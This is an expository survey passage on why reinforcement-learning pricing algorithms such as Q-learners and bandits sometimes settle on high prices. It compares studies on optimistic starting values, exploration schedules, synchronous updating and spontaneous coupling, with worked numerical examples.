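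Asker and colleagues conclude that random experiments are not a simple fix. The experiments also take up many periods. At θ = 10, a seller draws its price at random in about 44% of the 10,000 periods. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues interpret the same results as support for their view, because more random exploration brought prices closer to equilibrium. They attribute the remaining gap to the optimistic starting values, which Asker and colleagues never removed.

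### What explains the difference

The teams' questions were partly different. Asker and colleagues asked whether adding random trials would repair an optimistic learner, while Calvano and colleagues asked what happens when random exploration replaces optimism. Their settings also differed in other ways.

Sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market had more random trials per price. Under the usual fade-out rule, which *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) writes as ε = e^(−βt), a seller makes about 1/β random draws in total. With the reported β of 0.0004 that comes to 2,500, or about 167 for each of the 15 prices, nearly four times as many as at θ = 10. (Sellers with memory have 3,375 Q-values to estimate, so the same β would give them less than one random trial per value.)

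The length of the price list doesn't seem to determine the outcome, though. When Calvano and colleagues used 100 prices, their randomly exploring sellers still ended almost exactly at cost. If β was unchanged, each seller tried each price at random only about 25 times. Sellers in the other market tried each price 26 times at θ = 6, yet their median price was 5.01 against a cost of 2.

That leaves the starting values, but how much they matter depends on θ. Each time a seller charges a price, the weight of that price's starting value shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. With α = 0.1, 23% of it is left after 14 trials. A starting value of 20 then still contributes 4.6 to the estimate, more than any price earns in a tie. After 48 trials only 0.6% is left, which contributes about 0.1. At θ = 10, then, hardly anything remains of the original optimism in the estimates themselves, yet the median price is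 still 4.15. (Calvano and colleagues' learning rate of 0.3 would erase the starting values much faster.)

The way exploration ended may account for some of the rest. At θ = 10, the rival was still choosing 40% of its prices at random when exploration stopped. Suppose it charged 2.13 the rest of the time. A seller charging 6 would then win the market in about 16% of periods and earn 0.64 on average, while undercutting to 2.03 would earn 0.03. The rival's random prices thus make a middling price look much better than a competitive one. When all exploration stops at once, the sellers' estimates still reflect a rival that often prices at random. A tie at any price above about 3.3 earns more than 0.64, so the sellers can get stuck at such a price, and three quarters of the runs ended at 3.34 or higher. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, ε had fallen to about 2% by period 10,000 and kept falling,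 so the sellers had time to correct their estimates.

This calculation is only suggestive. A direct test would rerun the θ = 10 experiment with neutral starting values, and then again with a gradual fade-out. Neither team reports such a run.

It is also unclear how reliably random exploration leads memoryless sellers to competitive prices. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, support Calvano and colleagues on this point, with evidence that seemingly collusive behaviour can stem from insufficient exploration. But Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that random trials can have the same effect as optimistic starting values when δ is high. If the best-looking price has a Q-value of 10 and δ is 0.95, a random trial that earns nothing still pulls the tested price's estimate towards 9.5, the discounted value of continuing. Low prices therefore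 look better than they are. When a seller undercuts and wins, its profit falls short of the inflated estimate, and it returns to a higher price. Xu and Zhao prove that sellers who keep exploring eventually reach the competitive price from any starting values, but the time this takes grows extremely fast with δ.

### Whether the effect carries over to other algorithms

Optimistic starting values can drive exploration only if the algorithm stores a separate estimate for each price and updates it only when the seller charges that price. Tabular Q-learning and simple bandits both do this. For these algorithms the result looks solid, since two teams found it with different costs, price lists and learning rates. However, optimistic starting values are not sufficient for high prices. When Asker and colleagues gave the same starting values to sellers that updated all their estimates every period,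 prices fell to the competitive level within about 115 periods.

Optimistic starting values have no exact counterpart in a neural network. One update changes the network's estimates for many prices at once, so a disappointing result at 6 may also lower the estimate for 5.90 before the seller has tried it. An algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of its prices directly may have no estimates to inflate. The most similar algorithm is the upper-confidence-bound bandit, whose bonus for rarely tried prices is also a form of optimism. But that bonus grows again when the seller hasn't tried a price for a while, so the bandit returns to old prices long after an optimistic Q-learner would have stopped. High prices from such a bandit, as in the experiments of Hansen, Misra and Pai, therefore need a separate explanation.

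Almost any algorithm can explore randomly, but the effect on prices varies even within Q-learning. Memoryless sellers priced competitively under Calvano and colleagues' ε-greedy rule and collusively under Waltman and Kaymak's Boltzmann rule. The high prices that came from optimistic starting values are specific to learners that store and update one estimate at a time. For any other algorithm, prices depend less on whether it explores randomly than on whether it retests a price cut after its rival has settled down and then gives the result enough weight to change its price.

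## Exploration that continues and exploration that fades out

A seller that never stops exploring will eventually retest every price cut, even against a rival whose behavior has settled, while a seller whose exploration fades out may never do so. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) show in *The Illusion of Collusion* how this difference affects prices when sellers have no memory.

### Three classes of learner

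Douglas and colleagues sort learning algorithms by the role of chance in their choices:

- **Persistently random** learners always give every price at least some fixed minimum chance, however long the game lasts.
- Learners that are **greedy in the limit** choose at random early on, but in a stable environment their chance of charging the best-looking price approaches 1. The simplest is explore-then-commit, which works much like an A/B test. It tries prices at random for a set number of periods and then always charges the one with the highest average profit.
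- **Deterministic** learners never draw at random. Their past prices and profits fully determine their next price.

| Algorithm | Class |
|---|---|
| ε-greedy with a constant ε | Persistently random |
| Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature | Persistently random |
| ε-greedy with a fading ε, as in the 2020 experiments of Calvano and colleagues | Greedy in the limit |
| Boltzmann exploration with a temperature that falls to zero | Greedy in the limit |
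| Explore-then-commit with random trials | Greedy in the limit |
| Explore-then-commit that tries prices in a fixed order | Deterministic |
| UCB bandit | Deterministic |
| Q-learning with optimistic starting values and no random trials | Deterministic |

A deterministic learner can still explore a great deal, as UCB bandits do.

### High prices need matching experiments

In the model of Douglas and colleagues, two sellers each choose between a high and a low price. The model scales profits so that a seller who undercuts its rival earns 1 and the rival earns 0. Each earns h if both charge the high price and l if both charge the low one, with 1 > h > l > 0. In the market with prices of 0.5 and 2, dividing all profits by 1.25 gives h = 0.8 and l = 0.5.

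Each seller sees only its own profits. Its estimate for each price is the plain average of all the profits it has earned at that price, so old profits count as much as recent ones, and it gives no weight to future profits. Douglas and colleagues say that the sellers have learned to collude if, from some period on, both always have a higher estimate for the high price than for the low one.

Let m(H) be the share of a seller's high-price periods in which its rival also charged the high price, and m(L) the corresponding share for the low price. The seller's estimate for the high price is then h × m(H). Its estimate for the low price is 1 − (1 − l) × m(L), because it earns l when the rival matches and 1 when it doesn't. The high price looks better if

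h × m(H) + (1 − l) × m(L) > 1

Suppose the rival charges the high price a fraction q of the time, whatever the seller does. Then m(H) = q and m(L) = 1 − q, and the left-hand side is a weighted average of h and 1 − l, which are both below 1, so the condition fails. A high price can therefore look better only if the two sellers' prices have tended to match. In the two-price market, matching 80% of the time at each price is just enough, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.04.

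**Persistently random sellers.** Douglas and colleagues prove that two sellers with a constant ε never learn to collude, however small ε is. Whichever prices the sellers currently favour, their average profits drift towards values that are higher for the low price. Suppose that ε = 0.1 in the two-price market and both sellers favour 2. Each faces a rival that charges 2 in 95% of periods, so its average profit tends towards 0.95 at a price of 2 and 1.22 at a price of 0.5. Eventually one of them switches to 0.5. If both favour 0.5, the averages tend towards 0.05 at a price of 2 and 0.66 at a price of 0.5, so neither has a reason to switch.

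This can take a long time. Suppose a seller with ε = 0.01 favours a price of 2 after an early stretch in which both sellers charged 0.5 a hundred times. It now tries 0.5 only once every 200 periods and needs about 150 successful cuts to outweigh those hundred low profits, which takes about 30,000 periods.

The proof extends to other persistently random learners, but only if each seller's probability of charging the high price converges. Douglas and colleagues give a contrived counterexample in which both sellers charge the high price with probability 0.99 in even periods and 0.51 in odd ones. Their draws are independent within each period, but because the two probabilities rise and fall together, their prices match more often than they would if each probability stayed at its average. With h = 0.9 and l = 0.1, the high price earns 0.74 on average and the low price earns 0.57.

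Q-learners with a constant learning rate are a more realistic exception, because their estimates never stop changing. Waltman and Kaymak's sellers, who explored at a fixed low temperature, produced the collusive output most of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza show that learning algorithms can periodically coordinate on high prices. Customers would pay more in both cases, even though neither pattern would count as collusion under Douglas and colleagues' definition.

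**Deterministic sellers.** Two identical deterministic sellers that start together always end up favouring the high price. They begin with the same empty history, so they choose the same price, earn the same profit and again have the same history. As a result, neither ever gets data on what happens when one undercuts the other. In the two-price market, each earns 1 when both charge 2 and 0.625 when both charge 0.5, so both come to favour 2.

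The proof assumes that both sellers try each price at least once and that profits contain no random noise. The result is less certain when the sellers are not identical. In simulations, 41% of games between UCB sellers with different exploration settings ended in collusion, as did 38% of games in which one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other.

### Why more exploration doesn't always help

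Sellers that are greedy in the limit can end up at either price. With explore-then-commit, the outcome depends on how often their random trials match. Suppose two sellers in the two-price market explore for ten periods. Both charge 2 in four periods, both charge 0.5 in another four, and each undercuts the other once. Each seller has then earned an average of 4/5 = 0.8 when charging 2 and (4 × 0.625 + 1.25)/5 = 0.75 when charging 0.5, so both commit to 2.

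Longer exploration makes such coincidences rarer. As the number of trials grows, the sellers match about half the time, and the averages approach 0.5 for the high price and 0.94 for the low one. If the sellers explore for only one period, the probability of collusion is exactly one in four, since it happens only if both draw the high price. For longer exploration, Douglas and colleagues prove that the probability falls at least exponentially with the number of periods n, and give the approximation

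Pr(collusion) ≈ exp(−nC), where C = (1 − h + l)² / (2[h² + (1 − l)²] + (1 + h − l)²)

In the two-price market C is about 0.14, so every ten extra periods cut the probability by roughly three quarters. When n is small, the formula describes this rate of decline better than the probability itself. In simulations with 500 runs for each combination of payoffs, collusion also became rarer as exploration lengthened.

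For sellers with a fading ε, Douglas and colleagues set ε = η^t in period t, where η is slightly below 1. They ran 30 trials of 10,000 rounds for each combination of payoffs, at three values of η. With so few trials, each estimated share can easily be off by ten percentage points or more, but collusion was clearly common when l was less than about a quarter of h and rare when l was well above that.

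The explanation has several steps:

1. Early on, both sellers choose almost at random. Their prices match about half the time, so both come to favour the low price.
2. As ε fades, both charge the low price in nearly every period. Its average profit falls towards l, because the profits from early undercutting make up a smaller and smaller share of the total.
3. The sellers try the high price less and less often, so its average hardly changes. Over all those trials, the rival also charged the high price about a quarter of the time, which leaves the estimate near h/4.
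4. If h/4 is greater than l, the low price eventually looks worse than the high one, and the sellers switch.

Early competition thus leads these sellers to collude later. In the two-price market, l is 62.5% of h, so the rule predicts that the sellers will stay at 0.5.

A higher η means more exploration in total, but this mainly makes the outcome more predictable. Douglas and colleagues approximate m(H) with a beta distribution whose mean is close to a quarter and whose spread shrinks as η approaches 1. Their formula gives the following probabilities of collusion:

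| η | Expected random draws per seller | If l is 20% of h | If l is 30% of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | about 80% | about 21% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | over 99% | under 1% |

Ten times as much exploration makes collusion nearly certain in one market and nearly impossible in the other. With a fading ε, many of the later trials happen while the rival mostly charges the low price. Under explore-then-commit, every trial happens while the rival is choosing at random, so extra trials only average out random variation.

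The approximation follows one seller, assumes that the other's history is almost the same, and depends on the estimates being plain averages. A Q-learner with a constant α gives its early trials less and less weight. Its last trials of the high price come when the rival nearly always undercuts it, so if its estimates count only current profit, the estimate for that price should fall towards zero instead of staying near h/4. This may help explain why the memoryless Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues, which had a fading ε and an α of 0.3, ended up pricing close to cost.

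Douglas and colleagues also tested their bandits in a market with logit demand and 100 prices between 0 and 10, where the competitive price is 3. After 100,000 periods, sellers with a constant ε tended to favour prices near 3. Sellers with a fading ε generally favoured higher prices, and slightly more so when η was closer to 1. Explore-then-commit sellers set higher prices the less they had explored.

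This market is unusually favourable to high prices, though, because its customers always buy from one of the sellers. When both sellers charge the same price, they split all the customers, so each earns 1 at a price of 3 and 4.5 at a price of 10. In the standard logit market, where customers can choose not to buy, the monopoly profit is only about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

### How a price becomes permanent

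Chica and colleagues study Q-learners that remember last period's prices, and ask which price they will charge once they stop experimenting. From then on, a seller revises only the Q-values of the prices it actually charges, so any mistake about the others can last for ever. The sellers stay at a price p permanently if two conditions hold for each of them at the moment when experimenting stops:

1. **p looks best.** Q(s, p) > Q(s, p′) for every other price p′. This must hold both when s is the state left by the last experiment and when s is the state in which everyone has just charged p.
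2. **No other price looks better than p really is.** In the state where everyone has just charged p, Q(s, p′) ≤ π/(1 − δ) for every other price p′, where π is the profit a seller earns when all charge p.

The first condition makes the sellers choose p. The second keeps them from switching away from p once its Q-value has reached its true value of π/(1 − δ). Neither condition requires p to be the most profitable choice.

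In the two-price market with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, charging 2 for ever is worth 10. Suppose both sellers charge 2 in the last experimental period, and that in this state each has a Q-value of 9 for charging 2 and 8 for charging 0.5. Both conditions then hold. The sellers keep charging 2, and its Q-value climbs towards 10 while the Q-value for 0.5 stays at 8. A cut to 0.5 would be worth 10.25 if the rival returned to 2 afterwards, but neither seller learns this because both have stopped experimenting.

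Now suppose the two Q-values are 12 and 11, perhaps because the starting values were too high. The first condition still holds, but the second fails because 11 is more than 10. The sellers charge 2 at first, but the Q-value of 2 falls towards 10. After 69 periods it drops below 11, and they try 0.5.

The conditions can hold for more than one price at once. Suppose the sellers with values of 9 and 8 each have a Q-value of 6 for 0.5 and 5 for 2 after a period in which both charged 0.5. Charging 0.5 forever is worth 6.25, so that price can also become permanent. With the same Q-values, the sellers stay at 2 or at 0.5, depending on which price both are charging after the last experiment. A high price is therefore not enough to conclude that the market or the algorithm made it inevitable.

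Chica and colleagues prove that the same conditions apply to ε-greedy sellers with no fixed date for ending their experiments, as long as the values of ε over all periods add up to a finite number. Each seller then makes only finitely many random draws, and prices can stop changing after the last one. The usual rule ε = e^(−βt) meets this requirement.

The chance of a random price, ε, can fall to zero even if its sum over all periods is infinite. If ε = 1/t, for example, the sum grows without limit, so the seller retests every price forever, at longer and longer intervals, and the proof no longer applies. An algorithm can therefore be greedy in the limit and still never stop experimenting.

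How likely is it that sellers freeze at a given price? Chica and colleagues give a lower bound for Boltzmann exploration when all Q-values start at zero, based on the chance that the sellers charge that price in every experimental period. In the two-price market, with ten experimental periods and a temperature of 0.1, the bound is 2.2% for a price of 2 and 0.8% for a price of 0.5. Adding more periods hardly lowers these figures, because sellers that have charged 2 ten times in a row almost never draw 0.5 at that temperature. At a temperature of 1, the bound for a price of 2 drops to 0.002%. (A higher bound for 2 doesn't mean that freezing there is more likely.)

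Starting values alone can also determine the outcome. Chica and colleagues prove this for random starting values, but their proof requires the learning rates over the experimental phase to sum to less than 1/4. At a learning rate of α = 0.1, that allows only two periods of experimenting.

Thorough exploration makes the second condition much harder to meet at a high price. If the sellers have tested a cut many times while their rivals charged 2, the cut's Q-value will be close to 1.25 + 0.9V, where V is their learned value for the next state. This is no more than 10 only if V is at most 9.72, so the sellers must have learned that a cut lowers their later profits. Memoryless sellers can't learn this, so after enough testing they would find the cut profitable.

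### Evidence from other simulated markets

The trap can also arise outside simple markets where sellers post prices. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulate a few independent learning algorithms that buy and sell a storable good, with electricity batteries as the application. The algorithms see only past market prices and their own payoffs. They quickly reach decisions that look collusive, and Abada and Lambin show that imperfect exploration could be the cause.

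They also consider what a regulator could do. Enforcing decentralised learning, or intervening suitably while the algorithms were still learning, could bring the market to a socially desirable outcome. The timing matters if prices freeze as Chica and colleagues describe. While the algorithms are still experimenting, an intervention can change their estimates of the alternatives, but once they stop, someone would have to make them try those alternatives again.

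In their follow-up work, Abada and colleagues analyse two memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma, assuming that random fluctuations average out and that cooperation looks better to both learners at some point. If exploration stays constant, the learners do not end up cooperating. If it fades too quickly, they never learn to compete, because each period of cooperation reinforces their mistaken belief that cooperating yields a higher payoff. This mistake can also arise without fast fading.

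The team then simulated sellers that choose quantities and remember one period, with ε falling to a final value of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Sellers cooperated less when they explored more. In a survey of the field, Bichler and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that there is no collusion once ε-greedy exploration is large enough.

These simulations are weaker evidence for the "mistake" explanation than the analysis of memoryless learners. Sellers with memory can learn to punish, and a rival that picks at random one time in ten makes punishment harder to learn and sustain. Cooperation could fall either because the sellers learn that undercutting is profitable or because the extra randomness disrupts punishment. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to force a price cut, or an increase in output where sellers choose quantities, at each level of exploration and see whether the rival retaliates.

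## Algorithms that learn faster about some prices than others

A seller that picks a random price one period in ten still learns far more about its usual price than about the others. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that exploration matters because of this imbalance. In their account, prices depend on how quickly a seller revises its estimate for each price, and the exploration rule is only one influence on that speed. If they are right, a seller could stop experimenting and still price competitively, as long as it revised all its estimates at the same speed.

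The relative learning rate of a price is the speed at which the seller revises that price's estimate, as a share of the total over all prices. For a seller with two prices, the rates are:

| Learner | Favoured price | Other price |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, no exploration | 100% | 0% |
| Asynchronous, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Asynchronous, ε = 0.67 | about 67% | about 33% |
| Synchronous, any ε | 50% | 50% |

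### From random steps to a smooth path

Banchio and Mantegazza study a class of algorithms they call reinforcers. A reinforcer keeps one number for each action, adjusts these numbers in response to its payoffs, and uses a fixed rule to turn them into probabilities of choosing each action. Memoryless Q-learning and Exp3 are both reinforcers.

Their main theorems cover reinforcers that treat all actions alike except for the speed of learning. The estimate for a price p changes at the rate

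(learning rate of p) × [U + V]

where U rises with the profit that p can be expected to earn and falls as the current estimate of p rises, and V is the same for every price. For Q-learning this becomes

dQ(p)/dt = α Pr(p) × [expected profit from p − Q(p) + δ max Q]

where Pr(p) is the probability that the seller charges p. The seller's own exploration affects only Pr(p), and therefore only the learning rates. Its rival's exploration affects the expected profit.

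This equation replaces a jumpy, random process with a smooth path. To derive it, Banchio and Mantegazza let the sellers update their estimates at random moments, then make the updates n times as frequent and each one n times smaller. As n grows, the randomness averages out, and the estimates follow a path that depends only on their starting values. The method suits markets where sellers reprice very often and no single sale changes an estimate much.

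### How two sellers drift back to the high price

In simulations, pairs of Q-learners with a constant ε often cooperated most of the time, with brief, irregular spells of competition. Punishment can't explain the cooperation, because the learners had no memory. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute it to spontaneous coupling, in which the two learners' estimates become linked because their payoffs depend on what both of them do.

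The two-price market shows how this can happen. Let α = 0.1 and δ = 0, so that each Q-value estimates current profit only. Both sellers start with Q(2) = 1 and Q(0.5) = 0.8, and both charge 2. Seller A occasionally tries 0.5 and earns 1.25 each time. After six such trials, its Q(0.5) is 1.011, and it switches to 0.5. The table starts at that point, assuming that neither seller experiments again for a while and that B's Q(2) had recovered to 1 before A's last trial.

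| Periods since A's last trial | A's Q(0.5) | A's Q(2) | B's Q(0.5) | B's Q(2) | Next prices (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.011 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.5, 2 |
| 2 | 1.056 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.729 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.767 | 0.729 | 2, 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.729 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 14 | 0.792 | 0.729 | 0.798 | 0.729 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 19 | 0.724 | 0.729 | 0.727 | 0.729 | 2, 2 |

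B loses all its customers and soon matches the cut. With both at 0.5, each earns only 0.625, so both values of Q(0.5) fall. The values of Q(2) don't change while neither seller charges 2. Three times, A returns to 2 alone, earns nothing and goes back to 0.5 after one period. In period 20, Q(2) is higher than Q(0.5) for both sellers, so they raise their prices together. Each then earns 1, which seems to confirm that the increase was right.

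The sellers' estimate of the value of charging 2, Q(2), is too high. A price of 2 earns nothing against a rival charging 0.5, but a seller that favours 0.5 rarely tries 2, so its estimate still mostly reflects the periods when both charged 2. More exploration would correct the estimate sooner.

### How much exploration breaks the link

Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how much exploration is enough in a family of prisoner's dilemmas. Two players have $2 each and can keep it or put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Each player ends up with 2g if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets g and the other gets 2 + g. Investing costs a player 2 − g whatever the other does, so keeping the money is dominant, but the cost is very small when g is close to 2.

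Their Proposition 1 assumes that both players start with the same estimates. Cooperation can then persist only if ε is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

| g | Cost of investing | Threshold for ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $0.80 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | $0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1.8 | $0.20 | 0.67 |

At g = 1.8, (2 − g)/g is 1/9 and its square root is 1/3, so the threshold is about 0.67. The players would have to choose at random in two periods out of three before competition became certain. Simulations of this kind usually set ε at 0.1 or less.

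Above the threshold, both players end up favouring the dominant action from any common starting point. Below it, the starting estimates decide. From some the players learn to compete, and from others they reach a point where both actions look equally good and they keep switching between them. This point is the smooth version of the cycle. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the equations imply that they favour investing about 99% of the time. (Two sentences in the paper's discussion state the threshold the wrong way round, as if cooperation required a high ε. The proposition and its proof both have cooperation persisting below the threshold.)

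In the two-price market, undercutting gains 0.25 against a high-priced rival and 0.625 against a low-priced one, so the market does not belong to this family. The same method still applies, and at ε = 0.1 it implies that both sellers favour a price of 2 about 95% of the time once they are in the cycle.

The assumption of equal starting values limits the result. Without it, the equations become chaotic, and two paths that start almost identically soon diverge. Banchio and Mantegazza find numerically that the players still spend over 90% of the time close to the point where both actions look equally good. They take this as evidence that the cycles survive, but they do not prove it.

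Coupling can also lead competitors to divide a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that learned which of three search keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy, but in 18 of 50 runs each advertiser learned not to bid on its rival's brand name. This doubled their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

### Equal learning rates lead to the dominant action

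If uneven learning is what weakens competition, evening it out should restore competition. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that in any game with a dominant action, a learner with equal relative learning rates comes to favour that action, even if its rivals use other algorithms. If the dominant action only ties with another against some rival actions, the proof also requires every rival to keep taking each of its actions from time to time.

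The proof compares the learner's estimate for the dominant action with its estimate for any alternative. Because the learner revises both at the same speed, V moves them equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. When the two estimates are equal, the dominant action's higher expected payoff pushes its estimate above the other, and it stays there. If its estimate starts lower, the gap shrinks until it closes.

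One way to learn about every price at the same rate is to charge each one equally often, but then the seller can't favor the prices it learns are more profitable. The other is synchronous updating, in which the seller calculates what each price would have earned against the price its rival charged.

In the earlier two-price market, with the same starting values but no exploration, asynchronous sellers charge 2 and earn 1, which equals their starting value for Q(2). Q(2) stays at 1 and Q(0.5) at 0.8, so they charge 2 forever.

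Synchronous sellers also begin at 2, but after each period they work out that a price of 0.5 would have earned 1.25. Over six updates their Q(0.5) rises from 0.8 to 1.011. This is above Q(2), which is still 1, so both switch to 0.5. Each now earns 0.625, and Q(0.5) drops to 0.972. An asynchronous seller would go straight back to 2, because its Q(2) would still be 1. A synchronous seller works out that 2 would have earned nothing and lowers Q(2) to 0.9. From then on Q(2) falls towards zero and Q(0.5) towards 0.625, and the sellers never return to 2.

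Most pricing games have no dominant price, since the best price depends on what the rival charges. For these games, Banchio and Mantegazza prove the weaker result that ε-greedy sellers with equal learning rates and a small enough ε end up favouring only prices that remain after repeated elimination. Each round removes every price that earns less than some other price, whichever remaining price the rival charges. In a supermodular game with a single equilibrium, only the equilibrium prices remain.

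They also apply this theorem to the market of Asker and colleagues, where the cheaper of two sellers serves everyone, and conclude that the sellers must learn one of the two competitive prices. This conclusion is less secure than the theorem, because the elimination stops after removing the prices below cost one by one. Against a rival charging 2.03, for example, prices of 9 and 10 both earn nothing, so neither always earns less than the other. Random exploration by the rival breaks such ties and may make the argument valid, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover them.

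Asker and colleagues prove that if synchronous sellers who care only about current profit settle on fixed prices, those prices must be a competitive equilibrium, whatever the form of demand, but asynchronous sellers have some chance of settling on any price on the list. Xu and Zhao prove that two memoryless synchronous Q-learners do settle on the competitive price, from any starting values and without exploration, when the cheaper seller serves the whole market and there is only one equilibrium.

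### What happens when only the updating rule changes

The simulations in Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, come close to a controlled test because they change only the updating rule. The market, the learning rate, the optimistic starting values and the absence of random exploration stay the same. Each rule had 100 runs.

| Updating rule | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
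|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Synchronous | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Uses only the fact that demand slopes down | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

Synchronous sellers reached the competitive price of 2.13 after about 105 periods, while asynchronous sellers took up to 4,600 periods to settle. Asker and colleagues also ran a larger set of simulations, with 1,000 runs each for two, three, four, five and ten sellers. No synchronous run ended with prices above the competitive level.

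Full synchronous updating requires the seller to see its rival's price and to know its own costs and how customers respond to any pair of prices. In practice a seller may see only its own sales, and the third rule in the table is designed for that case. It relies on the fact that a lower price never attracts fewer customers than a higher one.

Suppose a seller charges 6 and sells nothing. It would have sold nothing at any higher price either, so it lowers its profit estimates for all of them. If it sells one unit at 3, it would have sold at least one at 2.50, where the profit per unit is 0.50. If its profit estimate for 2.50 is below 0.50, that estimate is too low, and the seller raises it.

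This rule removed most of the gap, but not by showing sellers that undercutting would raise their profit. Suppose both sellers charge 8.89 and sell half a unit each, for a profit of 3.445. The rule implies that a price of 8.79 would also have sold at least half a unit, for a profit of at least 3.395. That price would in fact have won the whole market and earned 6.79, but the seller can't infer this from its own sales. The guaranteed profit from a small cut is always slightly below the current profit, so the rule alone never makes a cut look worthwhile.

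Partial information has its effect earlier, while the sellers are working through their optimistic estimates. Every low price they try then also pulls down the estimates for higher ones, so they are less likely to settle on a high price. In the two-price market with Q(0.5) = 0.8, both sellers are already at 2 and the rule guarantees a profit of only 0.25 from a cut, so they would stay at 2 forever, like asynchronous sellers. The benefit of partial information therefore depends on where learning starts. Asker and colleagues also found a weaker effect with logit demand.

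Some marketplaces could supply the missing information. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that after each display-advertising auction, Google tells bidders the minimum bid that would have won. A bidder can use this figure to work out what its other bids would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that in auctions and similar mechanisms where honest bidding is the best strategy whatever others do, such feedback is enough for reinforcers to learn to bid honestly.

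Equal learning rates don't guarantee competition in every setting. Xu and Zhao summarise work by Decarolis and others, who found that synchronous updating made bidding less competitive in second-price auctions with three unequal bidders. That game has several equilibria, and the theorems don't determine which one the learners will reach. Sellers that update synchronously can also end up charging more than the competitive price if they remember past prices and value future profits.

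Unequal learning rates are also not enough to produce high prices. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.7, a player still learns almost twice as fast about its favoured action as about the other, yet both players learn to compete. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) gave memoryless Q-learners separate random clocks, so that the two sellers usually changed their prices at different moments. Prices were high when the sellers repriced together, but not when they rarely did so. "Asynchronous" here refers to when the sellers reprice, not to which estimates they revise. A seller that raises its price alone earns little until its rival follows, so coupling is much harder to sustain when the two can't move at the same time.

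### Does the smooth path mislead?

Xu and Zhao object that the approximation holds only when the learning rate is close to zero. In the approximation, each estimate moves by its expected change, so two sellers that start alike stay alike. Actual Q-learners update their estimates using the profits they happen to earn, so the estimates drift apart when one seller experiments and the other doesn't.

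To test this, Xu and Zhao simulated the investment game with settings that Banchio and Mantegazza had not tried. With the original settings the approximation fitted well, but elsewhere it often failed:

- Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 should have made cooperation more common. When g was 1.6 or less, it became rarer.
- The discount factor should not have mattered. When g was 1.6 or less, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.01 made cooperation much rarer.
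- Smaller learning steps should have brought the simulations closer to the smooth path. With ε at 0.00001, cutting α from 0.05 to 0.005 meant that cooperation appeared only when g was about 1.8 or higher.

This is probably because the approximation averages over many experiments. With α = 0.05, a learner replaces most of its old estimate of its favoured action in about 20 periods. At ε = 0.1, its rival makes an unexpected choice about once in that time, barely enough to average over. At ε = 0.00001, the rival does so once in 200,000 periods, so each unexpected choice acts as a separate shock, to which the learner fully adjusts long before the next.

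In the two-price example, such shocks can leave both sellers at 0.5. After the sellers return to 2 together, suppose that A is again the only one to experiment. This time it needs eight successful cuts before it switches to 0.5. B is slower to follow because its Q(0.5) is now lower, so the sellers no longer change prices together. A goes back to 2 alone five times, and its Q(2) falls to 0.59. Since 0.5 earns 0.625 even when both sellers charge it, A stops going back to 2. B later goes back to 2 alone once, with the same result. Both have settled at 0.5 less than 50 periods after A's last trial cut.

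The sellers could still return to a price of 2, but only if both tried it in the same period. With ε = 0.01, that happens about once in 40,000 periods. About once in 100 periods, one seller tries 2 alone and earns nothing, which lowers its Q(2) further. Once Q(2) is near zero for both sellers, raising it above 0.625 takes ten joint trials with no lone trials in between.

Xu and Zhao prove a general version of this for memoryless Q-learners with a fixed learning rate, in markets where the higher-priced seller sells nothing. Without exploration, two sellers can stay at any common price forever. With a small constant exploration rate ε, single experiments can lead them step by step from any such price to the competitive one, but leaving the competitive state takes at least two experiments at once. Simultaneous experiments are much rarer than single ones when ε is small, so the long-run share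 of time the sellers spend away from the competitive price approaches zero as ε does.

The proof excludes Boltzmann exploration, under which a seller rarely tries a price that looks very bad. The seller can then find it harder to leave a high price than a low one. Xu and Zhao cite Dolgopolov's finding that, under certain conditions, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can survive in the long run with this rule.

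### Why competition can take so long to arrive

The long-run outcome in this theorem can take a very long time to appear. When δ is high, random trials keep inflating the estimates for low prices, and Xu and Zhao trace how this delays competition.

When a seller abandons a low price because it earned less than estimated, its rival does the same and both jump back to higher prices. The estimate for the low price is now a little more realistic, but further random trials of low prices inflate the estimates again.

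Xu and Zhao compare this to a random walk towards the competitive price, in which each experiment moves the sellers one step closer, one step back or not at all. What matters most is which direction is more likely. The following figures come from their formula for the expected number of experiments, with illustrative probabilities:

| Steps to the competitive price | Forward 30%, back 20% | Forward 20%, back 30% |
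|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | about 99,500 |
| 40 | 380 | about 332 million |

Doubling the distance roughly doubles the time when forward steps are more likely, and multiplies it by more than 3,000 when backward steps are.

They fitted this model to simulations with two sellers and 100 prices. When both sellers explored at random, backward steps usually outnumbered forward ones. Preventing just one seller from trying unprofitable prices was enough to shift the balance towards competition. A higher δ delays competition because it both lengthens the walk and makes backward steps more likely. Lowering α can either delay competition or speed it up. At δ = 0.75, lowering α first delayed competition, then sped it up, then delayed it again.

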